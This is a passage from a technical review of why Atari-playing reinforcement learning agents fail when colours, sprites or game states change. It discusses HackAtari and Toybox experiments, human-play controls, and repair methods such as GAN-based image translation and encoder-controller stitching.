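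An agent may instead learn to tolerate changes in whatever varies during training, which would also explain these results. The wall in Breakout looks different after every hit, so training includes thousands of its states, from full to nearly gone. The cars in the standard Freeway come in several colours. But the paddle, the ball, the player's boxer and the empty space in the middle of the Breakout screen, where Gamrian and Goldberg put their rectangle, look the same in every frame of training. If so, agents fail when something that was constant in training changes, whether or not they control it. The effect of the rectangle is hard to explain otherwise, since the agent lost nearly all its points even though the player's paddle was unchanged.

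Researchers could separate the two explanations with options that HackAtari already has. One picks a new colour for the paddle and ball at the start of every game. If agents trained with that option kept their score when tested with a colour they had never seen, the more likely cause would be that the paddle normally looks the same throughout training. None of the 32 variants in the 2025 study uses this option.

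Neither explanation covers i-DQN's results in Amidar. All the other agents coped better with the new enemies than with the new player, but i-DQN did the reverse. It kept 529 of its 666 points when the player became a paint roller but only 70 when the enemies became pigs. In Star Gunner, i-DQN lost 83% of its score when the mountains disappeared and only 3% when they stood still. The same change can thus ruin one network's score and barely affect another's, so the harm can't depend on the picture alone. It is impossible to tell from these scores whether i-DQN differed because of its algorithm or just one unlucky training run.

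### Does a larger change in brightness do more harm?

Brightness may explain some of the pattern, since a greyscale agent receives only the brightness of each colour. HackAtari offers black, white, red, blue and green for most objects. The usual greyscale formula converts the pure forms of these colours to 0, 255, 76, 29 and 150 respectively. A white ball on a black background would lose 70% of its contrast if it became pure red and nearly 90% if it became pure blue, although a person would still see it easily in either colour.

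The name of a colour does not fix its brightness, however. The brick red of the earlier example, (200, 72, 72), has a grey value of 110, while a darker red of (150, 0, 0) comes to

$$0.299 \times 150 \approx 45.$$

Neither the 2025 paper nor the library's documentation gives the colour values for the named shades. If the red bricks have the brighter shade, a formerly leaf-green brick would look almost the same to the agents. If they have the darker shade, it would lose more than half its brightness.

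With the red wall, i-DQN's score fell from 259 to 103, and the two confidence intervals are far apart, so the wall did look different to the agent in greyscale. If PPO and DQN received the same kind of image, they also saw a changed wall, but without a similar drop in score.

Lower contrast may be part of the problem for the paddle and ball, since a dim ball may be hard to detect once the image has shrunk. But IMPALA still scored 76 points, against 1 for random play, so the red ball had not disappeared from its input. In Boxing, all six agents scored slightly below zero, so their scores don't show that the red boxer was still visible. It may have been close to the mat in brightness and hard to make out.

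To settle this, researchers would have to darken the paddle in small steps while keeping its hue. A gradual fall in the score would point to a loss of contrast, but the score could also drop suddenly after the first step. The published variants each have a single new colour, so they can't show whether the fall is gradual or sudden.

### Do some variants change more than the picture?

A simple way to check whether a variant is cosmetic is to run a random player on it. A random player chooses actions without using the screen, so its average score changes only if the variant has altered the game itself.

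Most of the variants pass the random-play check. In River Raid, random play scored 1,534 points with the old colours and 1,476 with the new ones, and in Star Gunner it scored 675 with mountains and 656 without. Both differences are well within the confidence intervals. Boxing, Breakout, Freeway and Amidar also pass, but the check is weak for these games because random play scores almost nothing on either version.

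Random play averaged 219 points on standard Asterix and 2,063 in the variant where the player is Obelix, so the variant changes more than the sprite. The appendix of the 2025 paper describes it as a change of character, but HackAtari's documentation lists it as a different, harder mode. Objects are probably worth more points in that mode. IMPALA's increase from 3,543 to 240,218 therefore doesn't show that the new sprite helped it.

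The formula for performance change subtracts the score of random play but does not rescale the points, so it can't correct for the difference in points between the standard game and the Obelix version. For PPO it gives a loss of 58%, but the agent's score fell much more steeply relative to random play, from 39 times as much on the standard game to 2.7 times as Obelix. C51 went from about 36 times random play to about 40 times, which suggests by this rough standard that it played equally well in both versions, yet the formula gives a gain of more than 900%. The ratios are also imperfect, since skill need not grow in proportion to the points on offer. Asterix is best left out of any count of cosmetic failures.

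Turning all the bricks red in Breakout probably didn't change how many points they were worth. According to the Farama Foundation's description of the game, the reward for a brick depends on its colour, so the change could have made all the bricks worth the same. But PPO, DQN and M-DQN all scored close to their usual totals, which would be unlikely if the value of most bricks had changed.

It is not certain what the River Raid variant recolours. The paper's appendix describes it as a change to the player's colour, while the documentation describes it as a new set of colours for every element of the game. The documentation's version is more plausible because the library has a separate option that recolours only the objects.

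### Video behind the game

In all of these variants, the new colours move only when the objects do. Zhang, Wu and Pineau went further in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by placing natural video behind Atari games, so that the background changes constantly and has no connection to the right move.

A low score in such a test shows brittleness only if the agents trained on the plain game, as in the tests with HackAtari. If the video also played during training, a low score shows that the agents had trouble learning to ignore it. Blüml and colleagues briefly describe the work as an evaluation of trained agents against abrupt changes of background, which suggests that the agents trained on the plain game but doesn't rule out training with video as well. That summary alone is therefore not enough to count the experiment as further evidence of zero-shot failure.

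### Are the altered games still playable?

A low score on a variant shows brittleness only if a competent player could still do well on it. Training new agents on the variant is one way to check. The 2024 paper did this for Freeway with cars of a single colour, using PPO agents trained for 10 million frames on three seeds.

| PPO in Freeway | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the standard game | 31.4 ± 1.5 |
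| Trained on the standard game, tested with one car colour | 24.6 ± 2.7 |
| Trained and tested with one car colour | 32.7 ± 0.8 |

Agents learn the game with identical cars as easily as the original, even from greyscale images, so the seven points that the first agents lost must come from what they had learned. The result agrees closely with the later study, in which PPO had twenty times as much training and dropped from 31 to 25. The extra training on the standard game evidently did not prepare the agent for black cars.

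*HackAtari* contains no such test for the other changes of colour or sprite, and its results may not apply to them. Even agents trained on the variant scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies and Donkey Kong without barrels, two variants that removed dangers from the game.

The 2025 study also includes agents that receive masks of the objects instead of the raw screen, which provide another control for some of these changes. One of these agents scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of boxer. Its score went from 259 to 256 in Breakout when the paddle and ball changed, and from 7,958 to 7,850 in River Raid. The rules and rewards must therefore have stayed the same in all three games. But because the masks don't depend on brightness, this doesn't prove that every object remained visible in greyscale.

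The other way to find out is to ask people to play. For the 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each person was assigned one of 15 games and went through three stages:

1. They practised the standard game for 10 to 15 minutes.
2. They played the standard game for another 15 minutes, and this time the scores counted.
3. They played one variant of the same game for 15 minutes.

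Participants received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 that depended on their scores. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after exclusions for stopping play or technical trouble. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another. Either figure gives roughly nine people per game.

Across the 15 games, people's scores rose on 13 variants and fell on two, both of which changed the game itself. Five of the variants were visual, including the doubtful case of Asterix:

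| Variant | Standard game | Variant | Random play on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | −2.8 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8.4 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Amidar, player as paint roller | 115 | 360 | 1.3 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 | 2,937 | 656 |
| Asterix, player as Obelix | 1,358 | 20,384 | 2,063 |

None of the human players' average scores fell, whereas the agents' scores collapsed. In standard Breakout, PPO outscored people with less than half an hour of practice by 391 points to 8, but on the variant the people outscored PPO by 10 to 4.

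These averages are weaker evidence than they look. In Boxing, people scored below random play on both versions, so the red boxer could hardly have made them play worse. The formula for performance change still gives a 53% improvement, because it divides by a very small number. The groups were also small and the results varied a lot. In Amidar, the confidence interval on the variant runs from 52 to 930 points.

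The order of the stages also favours the variants. Everyone played the variant last, after 25 to 30 minutes with the standard game, so some of the improvement may reflect practice, though tiredness may have hidden some of it. Having half the participants start with the variant would have separated these effects. People may also have had help that no agent received. The study's sample instruction page for Freeway states before play begins that all the cars will be stopped, although the consent form refers to "unknown changes".

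People also saw the games in colour, so we can't tell from their scores whether a red boxer or a red ball stands out in a greyscale image. The study did not test people on River Raid's new colours, the red bricks, the black cars or Amidar's pigs. The 2024 paper reports a smaller test of single-coloured cars with at least three players, whose average score rose from 21.7 to 29.3.

The evidence that a competent player could cope is strongest for Freeway, where people did well and new agents learned the variant from greyscale images, but the agents trained on the original game had only moderate losses there. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, people kept their scores, the rules were demonstrably unchanged and IMPALA could still return the ball some of the time, so most of PPO's 99% loss must be due to the agent. Scores collapsed most completely in Boxing and River Raid, but nobody has yet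 trained a new greyscale agent on the altered colours in those games to confirm that it can see everything it needs.

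## Can the changed picture be translated back into the familiar one?

The changed picture can be translated back in Breakout. Gamrian and Goldberg added a second network that redrew every frame to look like the standard game before passing it to the agent. They left the agent's own weights unchanged. The agent had scored 3 points or fewer with shapes in the background, but with the second network it scored at least 300 on all four variants. The method was less successful on a racing game whose levels differ in more than their looks. Other researchers have tried to match the internal activity of two networks instead of the pictures, but with poor results on Atari games so far.

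The method needs a function $G$ that turns an image $t$ of the variant into an image of the standard game. The trained policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives action probabilities for a standard image $s$, so on the variant the agent chooses its actions using $\pi(a \mid G(t))$. If the change is purely cosmetic, the function $h$ from the definition is a perfect $G$, but it still has to be found.

### Learning to translate without matching pairs

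$G$ would be easiest to learn from pairs of images that show the same moment of play in both versions. An emulator could produce these pairs by replaying the same joystick moves in each version. Gamrian and Goldberg wanted a method that uses only raw images and no knowledge of the game, so they used two collections of unpaired images, one from each version.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can learn from such collections. It pits a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced a version known as CycleGAN, which trains four networks together. For a Breakout variant, these are a generator $G$ from variant to standard images, a generator $F$ in the opposite direction, and two discriminators, $D_S$ for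 standard images and $D_T$ for variant images. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a variant image $t$ and a standard image $s$, which need not show the same situation.
2. Produce the translations $G(t)$ and $F(s)$.
3. Adjust the discriminators so that they give real images high values and translations low ones.
4. Adjust the generators so that the discriminators mistake their translations for real images.
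5. Translate both results back, and adjust the generators to reduce any difference from the original images.

The adversarial loss for $G$ covers the third and fourth steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_S) = \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log D_S(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{t}[\log(1 - D_S(G(t)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a collection. The discriminator tries to raise this number and the generator tries to lower it. The last step has its own loss, the cycle-consistency loss, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels:

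$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\lVert F(G(t)) - t \rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\lVert G(F(s)) - s \rVert_1\big]$$

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_S) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_T) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of cycle consistency. Zhu and colleagues used a value of 10.

The adversarial loss alone would not be enough, because a discriminator only classifies whether an image looks real. If $G$ turned every image with the ball on the left into a realistic one with the ball on the right, $D_S$ would still classify the results as real, but the agent would move its paddle the wrong way. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could pair the images in the two collections in any order and still produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real.

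Cycle consistency rules out many of these false pairings, but not all. Suppose $G$ removes the rectangle and mirrors the picture, and $F$ mirrors it back and restores the rectangle. The cycle loss is then zero, and since the Breakout screen is nearly symmetrical, the discriminators would hardly detect the mirroring. In practice, training probably produces the correct translation because a convolutional network can copy an object in place much more easily than it can move it across the screen.

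Cycle consistency also assumes that translation loses no information, which isn't true of every variant. In the moving-square variant, the square can be in any of three places. The standard game has no square, so a perfect $G$ would erase it, and $F$ would have no way to recover its position. The loss therefore favors a $G$ that leaves some trace of the square in its output.

### What shared weights add

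For its main experiments, the Breakout study used a related method called UNIT, which Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) introduced in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. UNIT splits each translator into an encoder, which compresses an image into a code $z$, and a generator, which draws an image from that code. The underlying assumption is that two corresponding images have the same code:

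$$z = E_T(t) = E_S(s), \qquad t = G_T(z), \qquad s = G_S(z)$$

To translate a variant image, UNIT encodes it with $E_T$ and decodes the result with $G_S$, so $G(t) = G_S(E_T(t))$. If the assumption holds, cycle consistency follows, because encoding the translated image gives the same $z$, which $G_T$ turns back into $t$. Cycle consistency does not imply the assumption, since two translators can undo each other without sharing a latent code.

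Liu and colleagues implement the assumption by having the two encoders share the weights of their last layers and the two generators share those of their first layers. The layers nearest the pixels stay separate. Each encoder-generator pair must also reproduce images from its own collection after random noise is added to the code, so the networks learn to draw the standard game from standard images as well as from variant ones.

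Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared weights don't guarantee that corresponding images get the same code, and they rely on adversarial training to bring the codes together. In a test that turned satellite photographs into maps, varying the number of shared layers from one to four made little difference. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) notes that UNIT depends on the two image collections having similar patterns. Images of Breakout with and without a rectangle easily meet that condition.

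### The repaired Breakout scores

Gamrian and Goldberg collected training images by running an untrained agent on both versions of the game. They used 100,000 frames from each version and trained the translator on one image at a time. An appendix compares UNIT with CycleGAN, and some of its UNIT scores differ from those in the main results.

| Variant | No translation | UNIT, main results | Training iterations | UNIT, appendix | CycleGAN, appendix |
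|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rectangle | 3 | 362 | 260,000 | 399 | 26 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 | 384,000 | 300 | 360 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 | 288,000 | 314 | 273 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 | 380,000 | 338 | 253 |

The agent had scored 302 on the standard game, so UNIT restored its play completely by this measure. CycleGAN did well on three variants but failed on the constant rectangle, which changes few pixels and which UNIT needed the fewest iterations for. CycleGAN's best score was on the moving square, where a perfect translation can't satisfy the cycle loss, so that conflict did little harm here. One score for each method and variant isn't enough to tell whether CycleGAN has a particular problem with the rectangle or just had a bad training run.

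Ideally, the network would have learned only to remove the added shape, but it had to learn to draw the whole screen. In its translations, it often added or removed bricks, smudged others, and sometimes left out the ball. The brick errors may be partly due to how Gamrian and Goldberg collected the images. An untrained agent rarely hits the ball, so most of its frames show an almost complete wall, whereas the trained agent soon knocks large holes in it.

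A missing ball is a predictable error for a method that compares images pixel by pixel. Roy and Konidaris (2020) argue in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* that translators of this kind prioritize whatever covers the most pixels and neglect small objects, even those the player depends on. This agent received images of 80 by 80 pixels, so a one-pixel ball would make up 1/6,400 of the picture. Leaving it out hardly affects the cycle loss, while a slightly wrong shade across the whole background raises it much more.

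### Was this transfer without any training?

Gamrian and Goldberg describe the method as zero-shot because the agent receives no further training. The translator, however, trains on images from the variant, and they used reward from the variant to select it. GAN training is unstable and its losses don't reliably show when to stop, so they had the agent play the variant with the translator at regular intervals during training and kept the version that scored highest.

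This selection can have given the translator very little information about the game. Choosing one version out of 50 conveys at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, and choosing one out of 500 conveys at most about 9. That is too little to specify how to draw a ball or a brick, so nearly all of what the translator learned must have come from the images. But the scores were needed to choose a version, so the method wouldn't help where the agent can observe the new environment but can't safely act in it.

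Picking the highest score also makes the result look better than it is. A perfect translation would give the agent the same expected score as on the standard game. Yet the agent scored 362 with the constant rectangle in one experiment and 399 in the other, against 302 on the standard game. Small drawing errors change a few of the agent's actions, and the resulting change in the game may happen to bring more points. Each number in the main results comes from a single test game, so choosing the best version favours lucky games. An average over about 30 new games with the chosen translator would be fairer, though it would be very unlikely to fall to 3.

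The evaluation games also affect the claimed saving in practice. Gamrian and Goldberg compare 100,000 frames of the variant with the 43 million needed to train an agent and speak of a hundredfold gain, but the 100,000 leave out the games they used to choose the translator. They do count those games for Road Fighter, the racing game, where they tested the translator every 10,000 iterations up to 500,000. At roughly 3,000 frames per game, the total is

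$$100{,}000 + 50 \times 3{,}000 = 250{,}000.$$

For the comparison of UNIT with CycleGAN, the appendix gives an interval of only 1,000 iterations, which means 500 games or, at the same length per game, 1.6 million frames. Even then, translation needs far less play than new training.

### Road Fighter

In Road Fighter, the player must finish a track without crashing before time runs out. Its four levels share the same rules but differ in more than appearance. Even a perfect translator couldn't guarantee that an agent trained on the first level would score as well on the later ones, because the first level has no winding roads to learn from.

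The A2C agent trained on the first level for more than 100 million frames and scored over 10,000 points there, but 0 on levels 2, 3 and 4. When a UNIT translator made those levels look like the first, the agent scored 5,350 points on both level 2 and level 3, and 2,050 on level 4. New agents needed 12.4 million, 31 million and 13.6 million frames, respectively, to match these scores.

The agent still drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions, but it was bad at avoiding other cars and collecting bonuses. The translator caused much of this. Brightly coloured cars are worth 1,000 points each if the player drives into them, but the translator made them red, like cars that the agent had learned to avoid. The agent steered around them and missed the points, even when it finished the track. At other times the translator left cars out, and the agent crashed into them.

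The red cars follow from the way a GAN learns. The discriminator accepts only images that resemble its real examples, which came from an untrained agent that never got beyond the start of the first level. If those examples contained no coloured cars, the discriminator would reject a correctly drawn one as fake, and a red car would be more likely to pass as real. A translation can therefore look convincing and still change what an object means in the game. In another case, the translator turned a diagonal stretch of road on level 2 into the starting line of level 1.

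In the same comparison, CycleGAN scored 6,000, 3,200 and 2,700 on the three levels, and UNIT scored 5,750, 5,350 and 2,300. Gamrian and Goldberg suggest that UNIT's shared weights help when the two sets of images are alike, as in Breakout, and that CycleGAN, which doesn't share weights, is better suited to levels that look very different. The survey's remark about similar patterns agrees with this, but CycleGAN's low score on level 3 doesn't fit well.

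### Learning from a flawed driver

The translated agent drove well enough to serve as a teacher. Gamrian and Goldberg recorded its play and used it to train a new A2C agent on each level, a method called imitation learning. The usual version copies an expert, so they adapted it for a teacher that makes mistakes:

1. Let the translated agent play five games, choosing its actions at random according to its own probabilities so that the recordings cover more situations.
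2. Discard any game that scores below 75% of what the agent gets when it always takes its most likely action. On level 2, the limit is about 4,000 points.
3. Train a new network with random weights to reproduce the recorded actions and to predict the points that followed them.
4. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, mixing in further practice on the recordings only while the average score is below 60% of the teacher's, or about 3,200 points on level 2.

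The last rule lets the student try things that the teacher never did, including some that bring fewer points at first.

| Level | Translated agent | After imitation | Frames with imitation | Frames from scratch to pass 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,350 | 10,230 | 38.6 million | 159 million |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10,300 | 21 million | 54.4 million |
| 4 | 2,050 | 10,460 | 13.4 million | 111 million |

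Imitation cut the amount of play by a factor of 2.6 to 8.3. The new agents receive the untranslated images, so they can learn that coloured cars are valuable, and they don't need the translator after training. They also copy the old agent's behaviour without its weights, which avoids the trouble fine-tuning had in Breakout. The learning curves average 84 copies of the agent playing in parallel, not 84 separate training runs, so it is hard to say how much the factors would vary between runs.

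### What the repaired scores say about the agent

The Breakout result shows that the agent kept its ability to play. Its weights were the same when it scored 3 and when it scored 362, so the low score came from how the network processed the changed picture. A learned translator could convert that picture back into the familiar one.

If $G(t)$ is exactly the picture the standard game would have shown, any program will play as well as before, including a huge table that lists one action for each known picture. A successful translation at the input is therefore equally compatible with a deep grasp of the game and with memorised responses to images, so it doesn't show that the network contains a visual part that failed and a separate, healthy part that understands Breakout.

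The translator's mistakes are more informative because they show which changes the agent can tolerate. The agent kept scoring when the translator removed, added or blurred bricks, although one extra rectangle had ruined its play. This fits the idea that agents tolerate changes in whatever varied during training. The agent also coped with frames where the ball was missing, perhaps because its LSTM layer retained information about the ball's earlier path.

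To find out whether the later layers hold a reusable skill, researchers have to replace the early layers and leave the later ones alone.

### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) splits an agent into two parts. The encoder, made up of the convolutional layers, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the controller, made up of the remaining layers, chooses the action. The paper joins the encoder of one trained agent to the controller of another, a method it calls zero-shot stitching. If an encoder trained on a red background works with a controller trained on the plain game, the controller's skill doesn't depend on the original picture.

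Simply connecting the two parts fails, because each training run ends with its own internal coordinates. Two encoders may arrange game situations in the same pattern but with the whole pattern rotated, and the controller then misreads every number. The remedy comes from *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), which replaces the coordinates with similarities to a fixed set of examples called anchors. If $x$ is the code of the current image and $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the codes of the anchors, the controller receives

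$$z = \big(\cos(x, a_1), \dots, \cos(x, a_K)\big),$$

where $\cos(x, a) = x^\top a \,/\, (\lVert x \rVert \lVert a \rVert)$ measures how closely two codes point in the same direction. Suppose a second encoder produces the same codes but rotated by a matrix $R$ and stretched by a positive factor $c$. Then

$$\cos(cRx, cRa) = \frac{c^2\, x^\top R^\top R\, a}{c \lVert x \rVert \; c \lVert a \rVert} = \cos(x, a),$$

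because $R^\top R$ is the identity for any rotation. The controller gets the same input from both encoders. In the 2022 work, joining the halves of separately trained image-compression networks in this way gave errors up to a hundred times smaller than joining them directly.

In reinforcement learning, the encoder keeps changing during training, so the anchors' codes change too. Ricciardi and colleagues steady them with a moving average, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the same problem and solution. Each anchor must show the same situation in both versions, so the method also needs paired images, which Ricciardi and colleagues obtain by replaying identical actions or recolouring the images.

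They tested the method on Pong, Boxing and Breakout with plain, green and red backgrounds, using PPO agents trained for 10 million steps. Each range below covers the average scores across backgrounds or combinations of backgrounds.

| Game | Ordinary agents, unsplit | Agents with relative codes, unsplit | Stitched directly | Stitched with relative codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 to 21 | −21 to −20 | −7 to 8 |
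| Boxing | 95 to 96 | 88 to 95 | −38 to −18 | 11 to 66 |
| Breakout | 132 to 298 | 77 to 146 | 7 to 15 | 14 to 71 |

Relative codes clearly beat direct stitching in Pong and Boxing, but the stitched agents play much worse than unsplit ones. The change of background can't be the main reason, because the average was still only 0, with a standard deviation of 20, when both halves came from plain Pong. A spread that wide is possible only if nearly all results are close to −21 or 21, so most likely some combinations of encoder and controller played almost perfectly and others lost almost every point.

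On CarRacing, a simulated driving task, stitching worked far better. With relative codes, the stitched agents averaged 776 to 810 points across grass colours, close to the 829 to 854 of ordinary agents. Ricciardi and colleagues attribute the difference to the precision each task requires. A driving agent can correct a slight steering error a moment later, but a paddle that stops slightly too far to one side misses the ball.

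A controller has to train on relative codes from the start, so this method can't rescue an agent that already exists. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. They take two ordinary trained agents and use the anchor pairs to estimate a map

$$\tau(x) = Rx + b$$

that carries the codes of one encoder into the coordinates of the other. On CarRacing, agents stitched this way averaged 786 to 859 points across the three grass colours. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on a platform, they averaged only 8 to 52 under normal gravity, against about 200 for unsplit agents.

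High average similarity between two networks can be misleading, because they may still differ where a small error causes failure. After the mapping, matching frames had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 in both tasks, compared with 0.30 or less before it, but the LunarLander spacecraft still landed badly. Although the 2025 study did not include Atari games, their need for precision suggests that they would behave more like LunarLander than like CarRacing.

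Stitching also has limited use against a purely cosmetic change. It requires an encoder trained on the variant, which normally comes from an agent that can already play the variant. Stitching saves training time when both the look and the task vary. In one example with four looks and four tasks, Ricciardi and colleagues needed 13 hours of training instead of 52, because they could assemble agents for the missing combinations from parts of trained ones.

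### Aligning the two pictures during training

Roy and Konidaris avoid both the translator and the pairs by training a single encoder that gives the two versions similar codes. Their agent learns by PPO on the original game and also receives unsorted images from the variant, but no rewards from it. A second network, the critic $f$, looks for differences between the two sets of codes. If $h(x)$ is the encoder's output, the critic tries to maximise

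$$\mathbb{E}_{s}[f(h(s))] - \mathbb{E}_{t}[f(h(t))],$$

with a limit on how steeply $f$ can change. The maximum estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if moving a pile of earth. The encoder tries to make this distance small while the agent tries to score points:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$$

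They tested the method on a simple pole-balancing task and on the 16 games of Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. They modified Procgen so that only the picture differed between the training and test versions, so the changes were strictly cosmetic. On the new picture, the method had the best score in 14 of the 16 games at the easy setting (five trials each) and in 12 at the hard setting (three trials each).

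One of the competing methods was VR Goggles, which translates images with a modified CycleGAN, much as in the Breakout experiments. It performed best on the pole task, where the pole fills most of the picture, but worse than feature alignment on Procgen as a whole, where the player's character is often tiny. Roy and Konidaris had to write their own version of VR Goggles and trained it on 2,000 images from each visual domain, far fewer than the 100,000 used in Breakout, though they report that more images didn't help. They also don't mention selecting translators by game score, so translation may work better than this comparison suggests.

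Matching distributions has the same weakness as an adversarial loss without cycle consistency. The two sets of codes can overlap perfectly while individual situations are swapped, and the critic would not detect the swap. The Procgen scores suggest that this didn't happen often. The method also needs images of the variant while the agent is still training, so it can prepare a new agent for a known change of picture but can't repair one that has already been trained.

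## What do edits to the state of the game reveal?

Edits to the state of a game can help show which objects an agent's play depends on. In Pong, most trained agents start to lose when the opponent's paddle stops moving while the ball moves towards them, although the ball looks and behaves as usual. In Amidar, filling in a single stretch of track before the game begins can reduce an agent's reward by about 90%. These edits change the game as well as the picture, so a low score has more possible causes than it does after a recolouring.

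### Why change one object at a time?

We can write the state of a game as a list of variables, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, such as the height of the ball, the height of each paddle and the score. An edit replaces one of them, $s_i$, with a new value and leaves the others unchanged. If the agent then acts differently, its behaviour depends on $s_i$ in some way.

Ordinary play rarely shows which variables an agent relies on, because the variables change together. If the ball and the opponent's paddle always move up and down together, an agent that follows the ball makes the same moves and gets the same score as one that follows the paddle. Researchers have to move one object independently of the other to find out which one the agent follows.

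However, the agent receives only the picture, so every visible edit to the state also changes what it sees. Adding a constant rectangle to the background ruined the play of Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent, even though the rectangle carried no information useful for playing. A low score after an edit may therefore mean that the agent relied on the edited object for information, or only that the new picture was unfamiliar.

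### Rewriting the games

*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) made such edits easier by rewriting three Atari games from scratch: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Toybox separates a game's settings, such as the kinds of enemies, from the data that change from frame to frame, such as the enemies' positions. A researcher can pause the game at any moment, export the state, change it and resume play from there.

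HackAtari overwrites the memory of the original game. Toybox lets researchers change the rules, so a few lines of code can replace the enemies in Amidar with enemies that chase the player. But HackAtari covers many more games than the three that Toybox imitates, and it can test agents that other people trained on the ALE.

Exact imitation was impossible because the original source code is not public and the printed manuals contain mistakes, such as a nonexistent row of bricks in the Breakout manual. Tosch and colleagues instead checked whether agents did about equally well in both versions. They trained ten agents per game with each of three methods (A2C, PPO and ACKTR, another actor-critic method) and had every agent play 30 games. Scores and rankings were similar in Breakout and Amidar. Toybox has only the first level of Space Invaders, so scores in that game are not comparable.

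### Amidar from positions that never occur

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used an earlier rewrite of Amidar, called Intervenidar, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The player walks along a grid of 88 track segments and earns a reward the first time it covers each one. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the episode.

Witty and colleagues divide the states of a game into three classes, according to whether the trained agent could have met them:

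- **On-policy states** are those that the agent reaches with more than some small probability $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy would reach but this agent's policy does not.
- **Unreachable states** are valid positions that no policy reaches from the normal start. A board on which a distant segment is already filled when the game begins is an example.

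With enough exploration, an agent could play perfectly in the first two classes by memorising the best action for every reachable state, without learning a general rule. Witty and colleagues therefore regard unreachable states as the real test of generalisation.

The main agent was a DQN with several later improvements. It received four greyscale images as input and trained for about 50 million actions, until its reward levelled off. The researchers then started games from edited positions. For each kind of edit, they also trained a new agent on the edited game to see how much reward an agent could earn there.

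| Edit before play begins | Reward of an agent trained on the edited game, relative to the main agent on the standard game |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical track segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four separate segments | 77% |
| Start the player on a random free tile, away from enemies | 90% |

The main agent did worst with filled segments and with a new starting position. It mostly stood still in those games and often died without covering any segments. Agents trained on these two edits reached 77% and 90% of the standard reward, so the edits did not make Amidar much harder. The agent trained with enemies removed reached 14%, which is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Its training probably went wrong, so its score is a poor measure of how hard the game is with this edit.

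Witty and colleagues also compared the reward that the network predicted with the reward that the agent went on to collect. For a state $s$ and policy $\pi$, the error is

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s),$$

where $\hat{v}(s)$ is the network's estimate and $v_\pi(s)$ is the actual value of continuing with the agent's policy. On the standard game the errors were small and about as often positive as negative. In off-policy and unreachable states the network always predicted too much. The agent that stood still was thus estimating a future reward that it did nothing to earn.

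In the network's last layer, the activity for filled segments and new starting positions lay far from anything that occurred in training, so the agent didn't fail by confusing these states with ordinary ones. But this doesn't show whether the failure came from the game state or its appearance, because filling a segment also recolours a small part of the screen.

The agent failed partly because it had seen little variety in training, where the game was deterministic and always began the same way. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent collected almost twice as much reward on all five kinds of edit. It also did almost twice as well when it took over partway through games that people had begun. With a shifted enemy, it nearly matched the agent that had trained on that edit. Longer training on the standard game slightly reduced the reward on edited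 games.

Later tests by Blüml and colleagues suggest that more variety in training doesn't completely solve the problem. Their agents had trained with sticky actions, which make every game run differently. Swapping the positions of the two fighters in Boxing still lowered DQN's score from 92 to 47, PPO's from 99 to 57 and C51's from 77 to −16. IMPALA scored 94 with or without the swap.

### Avoiding enemies or remembering their paths

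In the original Amidar, enemies walk in fixed loops, and Tosch and colleagues concluded that the program probably reads their positions from a timetable. If researchers move an enemy next to the player, it jumps to its next scheduled position a moment later. To test whether an agent avoids enemies, researchers therefore first have to change the game so that enemies continue from wherever they are placed.

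Tosch and colleagues used Toybox to test an A2C agent against four kinds of enemies. The agent had trained against enemies that followed the timetable. In the tests, one kind kept to the timetable, another bounced off the edges of the board, a third turned at random at each junction, and the last wandered until the player was in its line of sight and then gave chase. In a harder test, all the enemies started close to the player.

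The agent did surprisingly well in the harder test, but only because it used its jumps at the start of the game to get past the enemies. Without the jump button, it died quickly against every kind of enemy except those that followed the timetable. Tosch and colleagues took this as a sign that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

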